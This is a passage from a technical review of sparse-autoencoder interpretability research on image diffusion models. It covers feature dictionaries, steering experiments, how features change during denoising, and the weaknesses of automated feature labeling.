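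A single picture still has hundreds of active features, which is too many to paint with. Goodfire grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization. The method starts from a table $V$ with one row for each of the 256 positions and one column for each feature, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

$$V \approx WH .$$

Each row of $H$ is a factor, meaning a weighted set of features, and the matching column of $W$ gives the factor's strength at every position. Suppose two positions on a dog have the feature strengths (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), and a position on the grass has (0, 0, 3). Two factors are enough to reproduce these values. The first is (2, 1, 0), with strengths 1, 2 and 0 at the three positions, and the second is (0, 0, 3), with strengths 0, 0 and 1.

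Three to eight factors usually divided a picture most intuitively. With three, one example split into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. Painting sets a factor's strength at new positions, dragging moves its strengths across the grid, and changing the weights in $H$ alters the object itself. Goodfire changed these weights to turn a sailboat into a ship with large sails. Unlike the dictionary features, which apply to all pictures, the factors are specific to one picture.

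No single feature in the dictionary represented a whole cat's head. Separate features represented cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around the face, among others. Painting with the full factor, which combined these features, produced a cat's head, but painting with only its strongest feature produced a different creature. An everyday concept can therefore correspond to a blend of several dictionary features, although in other cases one feature dominated the factor.

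Some features were much more specific than Goodfire expected so early in the network, such as those for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. But when a prompt included a particular person, down.2.1 used general features for a human face, and later cross-attention layers added the details that made the face recognizable.

Goodfire also named its features differently from Surkov's team. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet three pictures, generated from an empty prompt while steering toward the feature, and had it write a label. These labels describe the feature's effect, whereas Surkov's team had GPT-4o write descriptions mainly from pictures in which the feature was already active. Goodfire's method fails for features that encode position. One feature was active only in the four corners of the picture and another only along the top border, but steering the whole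 image toward them produced pictures with uninterpretable or misleading labels. Activation maps show much more clearly what these features respond to.

The features most relevant to combining concepts are those for actions and interactions. Painting a "squaring up to fight" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. A feature for holding one's face in distress worked on different subjects: a monkey used its paws, and a Minecraft figure used its block-shaped arms. This suggests that later layers combine the action with whatever is already there. Goodfire gives selected examples without success rates, so it's unclear how reliably the combination works.

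## How features change during denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a single denoising step, so those dictionaries can't show which features exist only at other stages. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations from the first, middle and last of 50 steps.

The researchers chose the U-Net's bottleneck and the nearest cross-attention block on either side of it, and recorded what each block adds to the residual stream. They did this at three denoising steps and kept the prompted and unprompted passes of classifier-free guidance separate, which gave 18 combinations of step, block and pass. For each combination, they trained two dictionaries of 5,120 features, one with 10 active features per position and the other with 20.

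With 20 active features, the dictionaries for the prompted pass explained 61% to 65% of the variance at the first step, but 45% to 57% at the middle and last steps. The later dictionaries therefore leave out more of what the network computes. Early activations are probably simpler because the picture has no detail yet.

### Labels from object outlines

Surkov's team had GPT-4o name the features. Tinaz and colleagues object that language models miscount and invent objects, that their answers depend on the wording of the request, and that they cost too much to run on many pictures. They labeled features by location instead:

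1. They generated pictures from 40,000 new prompts and saved every feature's map.
2. Three vision networks listed the objects in each finished picture, located them and outlined them.
3. They scaled each feature map to run from 0 to 1 and kept the positions above 0.1.
4. If this region and an object's outline had an IoU above 0.5, they added the object's name to the feature's list.

One feature collected "field", "pasture", "lawn" and "golf course", among other names. To compare features, the team averaged the Word2Vec vectors of the names on each list. (Word2Vec gives words that occur in similar contexts similar vectors.)

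The method scales well, but it can only label features by things that have an outline. It has no good label for "red" or for the left edge of an object, and it may label a style feature that covers the whole picture with the name of whatever fills the frame. Because the outlines come from the finished picture, a feature labeled "dog" at the first step is one that is active where a dog will later appear.

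Most maps covered a region with one kind of content. Some were nearly uniform, and the team thinks these indicate style or setting. Others were active only in corners or along borders, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect these are artifacts that the autoencoder uses to reduce its error when it runs out of meaningful features. But SDXL Turbo has such features too, and its activations contain information about position, so the features may be more than artifacts.

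### Predicting the layout from the first step

The labels let the team predict where an object will appear before it is visible. At each position, they combined the word vectors of the most active features. To find a church, for example, they marked the positions whose combined vector was close enough to the vector for "church". They tested this on the nouns in 5,000 new prompts by comparing the marked regions with the automatic outlines.

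At the first step, features from the bottleneck gave an average IoU of about 0.26, although the network's prediction of the final image still showed nothing recognizable. The score rose by the middle of the process and then leveled off. The block after the bottleneck generally gave the most accurate outlines, followed by the block before the bottleneck. The bottleneck was the least accurate, probably because its grid is only 8 × 8. The prompted pass gave better predictions than the unprompted one.

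A score of 0.26 is low. In Tang and colleagues' test of word maps, marking the entire image as the object scored about 0.20, though on different pictures. A better baseline would be to guess each object's usual position, since guessing that a church is in the middle of the frame would often be partly right. The later leveling off is also hard to interpret, because Tinaz and colleagues found that their late predictions were often more accurate than the automatic outlines, which limits the score even a perfect prediction could reach.

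The starting noise probably helps to decide where objects will go. At the first step, the unprompted pass receives only random noise and an empty prompt, yet its features predicted the layout to some extent. Any information they contain about this particular picture must come from the noise. The early outlines from Chen and colleagues' probes are also consistent with the layout forming early.

Features became more specific during denoising. At the middle step, the region predicted for "church" covered the whole building, while at the last step it left out the doors and windows, presumably because more specific features covered those parts. The names on a feature's list also became more alike. Their average similarity to their mean rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.66 at the last, while the similarity between different features' lists fell from 0.43 to 0.34. Part of this trend may come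 from the labeling, since a blurry early map can overlap with many kinds of object.

### Moving objects and changing style

The team tested whether the features affect the picture by editing the bottleneck in one stage of denoising at a time. The early stage was the first 40% of denoising, the middle stage was the next 40%, and the final stage was the last 20%.

In the layout test, they tried to force an object into one quadrant of the picture. They collected every feature $c$ with the object's name on its list and changed the block's addition at position $(i,j)$ to

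$$\Delta'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the quadrant,}\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

The strength $\beta_{ij}$ grows with the total feature activity at that position. A segmentation network then located the object's center in the new picture. The team tested ten objects, including a bee, a banana and a car, in all four quadrants.

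In the style test, they added one feature at every position, using features for cartoons, paintings, and beaches with sea and sand. They tested each feature on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's label by any amount.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edit succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance after style edit |
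|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Style edits made early in denoising rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Edits in the middle stage added a cartoon look or a sandy texture and left objects in place, while edits in the final stage changed only fine texture. Tinaz and colleagues concluded that the network determines layout early and style in the middle, and that only minor texture can still change at the end.

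The evidence is strongest for layout, since chance in the quadrant test is 25%. However, the team used a different strength setting in each stage, with 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The middle-stage edits distorted the picture even at 400, and a higher setting would probably have damaged it further. In one middle-stage edit, a teacup in the target quadrant turned into a book while the large book in the scene stayed where it was. This suggests the feature could still change what was at a position after it could no longer move the main object.

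The style results are weaker. An edit counts as a success if it raises the similarity score at all, so one that shifted the score at random would succeed about half the time. The 78% success rate for the final stage is therefore compatible with the team's view that those edits barely change the style. The comparison also favors the middle stage, because the team picked three features from top examples at the middle step and then used the features with the closest labels at the other two. The test also treats a beach as a style, although it is a setting.

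*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) supports part of the account in a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL. It trained one dictionary for four of the model's blocks and all 50 steps. For most concepts, the share of activity in down.2.1, the block that Surkov's team linked to composition, fell during denoising. The share in up.0.1, which they linked to color and texture, generally rose.

### Coarse and fine categories

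Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (*Revelio*, 2025) studied how the level of detail depends on layer and noise level. They added noise to real photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and averaged the activations over all positions. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer and noise level.

Each feature was scored on how closely it followed a dataset's categories. The score is the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten pictures that activated the feature most strongly, so zero means all ten belong to one class. The table gives results at a very low noise level for the bottleneck and three successive stages of the half of the network that expands the grid.

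| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 (varied objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 |
| First stage after it | 9.90 | 15.65 |
| Second stage | 8.59 | 21.33 |
| Third stage | 9.67 | 25.61 |

Bottleneck features separated ships from elephants and tended to group pet photographs by the animal's pose. The second stage had features for individual breeds, such as Persian cats, and the third responded more to textures such as grass. Kim and colleagues describe this as a progression from coarse to fine and back to coarse.

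The measure is poor because class numbers are arbitrary. A feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 has a smaller spread than one that mixes breeds 1 and 37, though neither is purer. Ten pets drawn at random from the 37 breeds would have a spread of about 10, so every value in the pets column is close to chance. Small classifiers trained on the same layers give better evidence. They identified the breed with 89% accuracy from the second stage and 70% from the bottleneck.

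The best noise level also depended on the task. On a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, the measure was lowest at 25 for breeds and at 200 for the varied objects. This fits the idea that broad shape survives more noise than the details of a breed. But Kim and colleagues didn't test levels above 500, so their results don't cover the early steps in which Tinaz and colleagues found the layout.

### One dictionary for all steps

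Separate dictionaries can adapt fully to their own step, and can include features that exist at no other. But feature 300 at the first step has no built-in relation to feature 300 at the last. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, instead trained one dictionary per block of the diffusion transformer PixArt-α and used it at every step. Before encoding an activation $x$, their method adjusts each channel according to the noise level $t$:

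$$x' = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. The adjustment compensates for changes in the typical size of activations during denoising, so the dictionary doesn't need different features for the same content at different noise levels.

The adjustment improved reconstruction moderately. In the better of two training setups, it reduced the squared error on new data from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and hardly changed the cosine similarity. In FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues found a larger benefit for their transcoders, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input. Without a similar adjustment, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

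Huang and colleagues also tested how well PixArt-α generated images when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activation. FID, where lower is better, rose only from 7.30 to 7.34 at the last block, but to 10.49 at the fourth. The score for following complex prompts fell from 0.412 to 0.141 at the fourth block, so the reconstruction there lost much of what the model needs to combine concepts. At the second-to-last block, a plain autoencoder had a better FID than the adjusted one (7.34 against 7.64), which makes the case for the adjustment less clear.

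The illustrated features include "near", "far" and "shadow", as well as an eagle and its beak. They were found by starting with 1,000 pictures of a chosen concept and looking for matching activity. The examples show that such features exist, but not what share of the dictionary a person could name. The main advantage of a shared dictionary is that a researcher can follow one feature through the whole denoising process, but the examples don't show this.

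### Features of a whole trajectory

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5's bottleneck at six points during denoising and joined the six activations at each position into one vector. A feature of this vector is a sequence of six directions, one for each point.

Most of an activation carries over from the previous one, so an autoencoder trained on these vectors would represent the same content again and again. The team therefore fitted a linear prediction of each activation $a_i$ from the one before and kept only the error:

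$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The autoencoder receives the first activation and the five prediction errors, or residuals. Suppose one channel has the values 0, 4, 2 and 1, and the linear rule predicts that each value will be half the previous one. The autoencoder's input for that channel is then 0, 4, 0 and 0, which is nonzero only at the step where the value jumps from 0 to 4.

The residual method changed which features the autoencoder learned. By the team's measure, 64% of features acted mainly at one transition, compared with 4% after training on the raw sequences. The measure uses the linear prediction, so it favors the residual method. When the team measured simple differences between neighboring activations instead, the figures were 59% and 37%.

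The timing test used 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, switching from one prompt to the other at one of four points during generation. A linear classifier then predicted the switch point from the change in feature strengths, where chance accuracy is 25%. Every design in the table had roughly the same number of active features over the full process.

| Design | Switch found, all features | Switch found, five features | Variance explained in activations | Variance explained in residuals |
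|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory, residuals | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Whole trajectory, raw | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate dictionaries, residuals | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| One shared dictionary | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

Separate dictionaries did best with all features because each feature belongs to one step, so the set of features that changed identifies the step. But they can't be used to track a feature from one step to the next. A shared dictionary can, but it is worse at showing when something entered. The residual method does both reasonably well, though it reconstructs the activations less accurately than a shared dictionary. It found the switch in 60% of cases without a classifier, using only the built-in timing of the five features that changed most.

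Yeung and colleagues also compared their method with a TIDE-style dictionary on DiT-XL/2, which generates images of a chosen class of object. With five features, the residual method identified a class switch in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style dictionary in 54%, against 33% by chance. But the overall size of the change in the TIDE-style features was enough to identify the switch in 90% of cases, without any information about which features changed. After the team removed differences in size, the two methods performed equally well with five features, but the residual method still did much better with all features.

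The features' timing did not make them easy to name. The team used a fixed rule to select eight features that act late, and only one had top pictures that shared an object (necklaces on display busts). Steering didn't clearly separate the designs either.

The prompt switches provide further evidence for the three-stage account. Later switches changed the edited region much less, even in the pictures that changed most. The 90th percentile of the LPIPS distance in that region fell from 0.63 for a switch at step 9 to only 0.04 for one at step 39.

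### Is it the same feature at two steps?

In all three approaches, how features appear to change depends partly on how the researchers built the dictionary. Tinaz and colleagues state that their features are not directly comparable across steps, and they matched them by label, so two features labeled "painting" may point in unrelated directions. Their cartoon feature, though, was number 1722 in all three dictionaries, which is very unlikely to be chance with 5,120 features in each. The dictionaries may have started from the same random weights, so even the agreement between separate dictionaries could partly come from how they were trained.

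In a shared dictionary, a feature keeps its number by design, but the direction it responds to can change. If the adjustment leaves both channels unchanged early on and multiplies them by 2 and 0.5 later, a feature with encoder weights (1, 1) responds to the direction (1, 1) early and (2, 0.5) later, which are 31 degrees apart. Huang and colleagues also list a training term that penalizes differences between neighboring steps in a longer 2025 version of their paper. If their features persist through denoising, this term may partly explain why.

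A whole-trajectory feature has six directions, which need not resemble each other. In the residual method they often do, partly because the linear prediction carries each direction forward.

Some of the persistence comes from the model itself. Yeung and colleagues standardized the channels of each activation and used the result as the prediction for the activation ten steps later. This explained 57% of the variance without any dictionary, and the fitted linear rule explained 67%. Surkov's one-step dictionaries also worked over several steps. Many directions evidently keep a similar role for much of denoising.

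A concept's strongest features change during denoising. Lei and Yao listed the five strongest features for a concept at each step and compared them with the list from the start. In down.2.1, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising, even though the dictionary stayed the same. The strongest features also depend on the starting noise. When Lei and Yao changed only the random seed, the overlap between lists of the ten strongest features was 0.525.

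To test directly whether features change between steps, one could train several dictionaries on the same step from different random weights and measure how well their features match. If dictionaries from different steps matched just as well, the model's features at those steps would very likely be the same. Any drop in match quality would show how much the model's own features had changed.

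## Does a feature do what its name says? 150 dictionaries tested

Researchers usually name a sparse feature after the pictures that activate it most and then steer with a few promising ones, so it is hard to tell how often a feature's effect matches its name. To test this more systematically, Xu and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries on two diffusion transformers, used a short phrase such as "red dress" to pick one feature, and measured whether adding that feature made the picture match the phrase.

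### Accurate dictionaries with few features in use

The two models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, can each generate a picture in one step. The team trained dictionaries of 18,432 features for five layers of each model, using three kinds of sparse autoencoder. TopK keeps the 64 strongest features at each position, L1 penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero. They trained each kind with five ways of preparing the activations or the autoencoder's starting offset, which gives 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 150 dictionaries.

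Besides explained variance, they measured the share of features active at least once in the last 256,000 training positions. They also sampled 184 features per dictionary and counted how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 new pictures, which they considered enough examples to judge a feature. In the table, "centered" means the autoencoder's offset started at the average activation instead of zero.

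| Dictionary for Nitro-1-PixArt | Explained variance | Features in use | Sampled features with enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, TopK, not centered | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Layer 2, TopK, centered | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Layer 14, TopK, centered | 0.9731 | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| Layer 26, TopK, centered | 0.9450 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Layer 26, JumpReLU, centered | 0.9614 | 5.6% | 4.3% |

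The dictionary in the first row reproduces the activations almost perfectly with about 280 features, and only one of the 184 sampled features had enough examples.

This may be partly because the formula for explained variance pools all channels, so constant differences between channels count as variance. Suppose one channel takes the values 99 and 101 and another takes −1 and 1. The pooled variance is 2,501. An autoencoder that always outputs (100, 0), without using any features, leaves a variance of 1 and scores 0.9996.

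Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, had a similar problem with FLUX.1 schnell. Most of the variation in its residual stream lies along a few dozen directions. A dictionary trained in the standard way could explain more than 60% of the variance with over 99% of its features dead. Rescaling the activations so that all principal components had equal variance reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%.

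Having enough examples does not make a feature good. A feature active in every picture passes easily, while a precise feature for a rare object may be active in fewer than the required 64 of 1,000 pictures. But the measure does show how few features an average may cover. Xu and colleagues also scored how alike each feature's example patches were. Centered TopK and centered JumpReLU had nearly equal medians (0.225 and 0.234), but in a typical dictionary the TopK score covered 75% of the sampled features and the JumpReLU score only 6%.

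### Finding a feature for "red dress"

Their method, D-Scope, doesn't need written names. It represents each feature by the average of its example patches in the embedding space of SigLIP 2, a network that, like CLIP, places images and text in a shared space:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures and find the position in each where the feature is strongest.
2. Keep the 64 pictures with the highest values and cut out a small patch around each of these positions. Leave out any feature active in fewer than 64 pictures.
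3. Embed the patches with SigLIP 2, average the embeddings with the activations as weights, and scale the result to length one.

In symbols, the visual centroid of feature $i$ is

$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu(E(P_{ij}))\Big),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is a patch, $a_{ij}$ the feature's activation there, $E$ the image encoder, and $\nu$ scales a vector to length one.

Direct retrieval picks the feature whose centroid is closest to the embedding of "red dress". It often finds a feature for dresses, because the phrase describes a dress as well as a color. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and searches with the difference.

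In a two-dimensional example, "dress" is (1, 0) and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). One feature responds to dresses and has the centroid (1, 0), and another responds to red and has the centroid (0, 1). Direct retrieval scores them 0.8 and 0.6 for "red dress", so it picks the dress feature. Contrastive retrieval uses the difference between the phrases, (−0.2, 0.6), which is (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length one, so it picks the red feature.

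### One feature against a dense direction

The benchmark has 100 target concepts, such as a red dress, a metal chair or an open umbrella, each in ten scenes. In five of the scenes the prompt leaves the attribute open, and in the other five it specifies a conflicting one, such as a green dress. A segmentation network outlines the object in the original picture, and the team then generates the picture again from the same noise and prompt while adding the feature's direction $\hat u$ inside the outline at layer 14:

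$$h'_p = h_p + M_p\,\rho\,R\,\hat u .$$

The mask $M_p$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, $R$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, and $\rho$ is one of ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5. At the highest strengths, the added vector is at least as long as a typical activation.

The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the phrase and a crop around the object, multiplied by 1,000 in the table. For comparison, the team also steered with a dense direction. They generated a picture from the target prompt, then took its average activation in the outlined region minus the original picture's. This requires the target picture, which D-Scope never uses. For SANA, the many-step model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled, the team reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

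| Model | Dense direction | Best dictionary, contrastive | Average of 15 dictionaries, contrastive | Average, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 (86%) | 30.6 | 21.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 (78%) | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 (86%) | 28.4 | 19.8 |

A single feature found from a phrase can therefore do most of what a dense direction does. Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval with every dictionary in all three models, so choosing the right feature is much of the difficulty. The three dictionaries with the fewest features to choose from steered worst. Among the other 12, having more features to choose from tended to go with better steering in the SANA models and worse steering in Nitro.

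The percentages are inflated, however, because the team tried ten strengths for each case and kept the highest score. They also used SigLIP 2 to select the feature, select the strength and measure the result, so an edit that SigLIP 2 happens to overrate has an advantage at all three steps. On SANA-Sprint, the dense direction even outscored a new picture made from the target prompt (38.8 against 37.9), but the new picture had no strength to tune.

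The dense direction went through the same selection, but no random or mismatched feature did, and the best of ten tries will often show some gain by luck. If a random direction gained 10 points this way, subtracting those points would lower the best SANA-Sprint feature only from 86% to 81% of the dense direction's gain, but would lower the average directly retrieved feature on Nitro from 62% to 42%.

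Better control of the target did not reliably reduce changes to the rest of the image. Compared with direct retrieval, contrastive retrieval reduced the change outside the object for 8 of 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 on Nitro, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. The mask limits where the vector is added, but attention in later layers can spread its effect anywhere in the image. In one example, doubling the strength did not improve the match to the phrase and nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

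Colors and textures were easier to steer than shape or state, such as whether an umbrella is open. Surkov's team had similar trouble steering poses. Both methods add the same vector at every masked position.

### Turning a style off

In a smaller experiment, the same team chose, for each of ten artistic styles, the feature whose share of total activity was most specific to that style. Wherever the feature was active above a threshold, they multiplied its strength by a negative number. They then tested whether a classifier still recognized the style. They also ran the edit meant for a different style, a control that the benchmark lacks.

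For each model, the team selected the dictionary that suppressed styles best while keeping other styles and objects at least 90% recognizable on average. The classifier no longer recognized the style in 54% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44% of Nitro's, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% in the control. Selecting on the test pictures inflates these results somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the difference from the control.

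Results varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. In SANA-Sprint, the edit removed "Mosaic" and "Van Gogh" from every picture, but it removed "Neon Lines" from only 2.5%. In Nitro, it removed "Neon Lines" from 90% and "Mosaic" from 33%. All these features were chosen by the same rule, so a feature's specificity to a style was a poor guide to whether it controlled that style.

The edit acts only where the feature is already active, so it is closer to the model's ordinary behavior than adding a vector wherever the mask allows. But the negative multiplier reverses the feature instead of removing it, so even if the style disappears completely, that doesn't show that the style depended on the feature.

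### Choosing features with supervision

He and colleagues argue that features learned without supervision often fail to match any human concept. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so a feature that is strong in smiling faces might represent any of these or a mixture. They did not measure how often features fail to match a concept, and their experiments include no features chosen without supervision for comparison.

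Their method, CASL, first trains an ordinary dictionary, with 65,536 features in the main tests, on the bottleneck of a face model. It then learns a linear map from the feature strengths $z$ to an edit of the activation:

$$\Delta h = Wz + b .$$

CLIP supplies the supervision, as in Asyrp, the earlier method for editing faces at the bottleneck. The team treated the features with the largest weights in $W$ as the features for smiling. To test them, the team trained classifiers to recognize a concept from its top-ranked features alone, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

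| Concept | 1 feature | 4 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Big nose | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Young | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| No beard | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 68% | 84% | 94% |

Even with supervision, the best single feature identifies smiling only two times in three, while 16 features together identify it almost every time. Smiling can therefore be decoded from a small group of features, but calling any one of them "the smile feature" would be misleading. Sixteen randomly chosen features would have been a useful baseline.

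The edits are weaker evidence about the features than they seem. Even when CASL edits with one feature, it adds that feature's column of $W$, which was trained with CLIP to produce a smile, rather than the feature's own direction in the dictionary. CASL's advantage over Asyrp on smiles also depends on the scoring network. CASL scored higher with one attribute classifier, Asyrp scored slightly higher with two others, and the methods tied with a fourth.

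### Scoring names automatically

For FLUX.1 schnell, Shabalin's team used Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe what a feature's strongest examples had in common, then used a separate call to judge whether the description fitted a given picture. They compared 64,000 sparse-autoencoder features, the neurons of the fully connected layers, and a dictionary made of data points, all at layer 18.

The data-point dictionary, called ITDA, needs no gradient training. It goes through recorded activations and adds an activation to the dictionary whenever the existing entries reconstruct it poorly, so every "feature" is an activation the model produced at some position in some picture.

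The autoencoder and ITDA scored about equally well. Neurons generally scored lower, though a few scored extremely high. Judged by eye, ITDA features mostly encoded colors, textures and regions, while autoencoder features more often picked out objects such as hats and faces. Because ITDA's stored samples scored about as well as the autoencoder's learned directions, a high score can't show that a learned direction is one of the model's own units.

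The effects of the autoencoder features also depended on the prompt. A feature for anime style changed pictures generated from "A cartoon" but not from "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature may have an effect only when earlier layers have produced something related to it. If so, the name "anime style" would describe what the feature responds to, but not all the conditions it needs to have an effect.

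### What the strongest examples leave out

A name based on a feature's top examples may not fit its weaker activations, which are far more numerous. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how a check can miss this mismatch in language models. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active at only 0.01% of text positions. About 90% of random samples of 1,000 positions would contain no active positions, so they could not test any description of the feature.

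They also weighted each feature by its share of the total activation. Across hundreds of language-model dictionaries, the features with the largest shares were harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of others. An average that counts every feature equally hides this problem, even though these features matter most for explaining an activation.

People can also be confident about a wrong name. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) showed 377 participants the strongest examples of features from six vision transformers, none of them image generators. Participants then either described a feature or clicked where they expected it to be active in a new picture. Descriptions were most confident for features from DINOv2, but the clicks were least accurate for that model. They scored 71 for DINOv2 and 86 for a supervised model of the same size, with chance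 at 50.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see a unit's top examples and choose which of two new pictures strongly activates it. When they replaced the top examples with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, apparently by ruling out the less likely picture.

Among studies of diffusion models, the layout predictions of Tinaz and colleagues come closest to testing this objection, because their labels did not depend on a few top examples. But each prediction used only the most active features at a position, so weak activations again had little influence. Surkov's team included some weaker examples when they had GPT-4o write descriptions, but did not score the descriptions on new pictures.

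### Split and duplicated concepts

A dictionary can split one concept among several features or give several features nearly the same direction. A feature can also have exceptions, such as a feature for dogs that stays inactive for poodles because a more specific feature activates instead. The name "dogs" would then describe the general feature correctly except on poodles.

Two results give some evidence of splitting in diffusion models. CASL needed several features to identify a smile reliably, and in Goodfire's study of SDXL Turbo, the strongest feature of a cat's head did not produce a cat's head when used alone. Neither result shows how common splitting is across a whole dictionary.

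Which features a dictionary learns may also depend on chance. Xu and colleagues cite language-model research in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds learned different features. They trained each of their 150 dictionaries from only one seed, so we can't tell from their results whether "red" would reappear as one feature in a second run. If it didn't, the feature could still be useful for controlling images, but it would be hard to call it a unit of the model.

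### Nameable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team measured how well each description identified the words that activated its feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance when the team gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, so the method doesn't give high scores regardless of the input.

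One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the data. Suppose the input $x$ is already a sum of a few sparse ingredients $z$, so that $x = Dz$. A layer with random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z ,$$

which is a sum of the same ingredients along new directions. An autoencoder can recover them although the network has learned nothing.

Features from random networks were less sophisticated and mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference. *SAEBench* (2025) reports a similar result for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Training raised the interpretability score only slightly but clearly improved results on most tests based on labeled concepts, though the random network did better on one of them.

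Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is insufficient evidence that a trained model's features are meaningful. The objection could well apply to images, since a random network might preserve the color and texture in its input. Shabalin's team raises this possibility for its own FLUX.1 scores and leaves the test to future work. Chen and colleagues ran a random-weight control on Stable Diffusion, but it tested probes rather than the names of sparse features.

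Steering is less vulnerable to this objection. A network with random weights can't draw a dress, so turning a dress red requires something the model learned in training. The style experiment therefore provides evidence for its features that interpretability scores can't.

### Do the neurons need a dictionary?

All these methods assume that the network's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. Cammarata disputes this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), proposing as a working hypothesis that most neurons are already interpretable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing ones. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which built its painting program on a learned dictionary.

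The argument begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated things. If lack of space caused superposition, the smaller networks should have had more neurons that combined unrelated things.

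For language models, the essay's preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

On this account, many of the apparent mixtures arise because neurons begin detecting additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These patterns would look unrelated to someone who examined the neuron only at the end of training.

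The results depend heavily on what counts as related. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly one defines a single job. People can often find a connection between two jobs if they look for one, so a blind comparison with jobs taken from different neurons would be a stronger test.

InceptionV1, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3 are also not diffusion models, and the results from diffusion models are less favorable to neurons. In FLUX.1, neurons generally scored below both dictionaries, and in SDXL Turbo, the pictures that activated a neuron were less alike than those that activated a sparse feature. But these comparisons measure nameability and have the weaknesses described above. On the editing benchmark RIEBench, neurons and sparse features did not differ significantly in most categories.

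A study of DINOv2 seems to favor dictionaries much more strongly. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) counted units that responded to almost exactly the classes in one branch of a category tree, such as whales. They found 479 among 491,520 sparse features, 6 among the same number of random directions, and none among the model's 61,440 original dimensions. However, the original dimensions are components of the vector that summarizes the image at each layer, not neurons in the fully connected layers. Cammarata's hypothesis is about neurons, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

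The neurons of a fully connected layer do form a kind of dictionary. Apart from a constant offset, the layer's output is exactly

$$\sum_n a_n w_n ,$$

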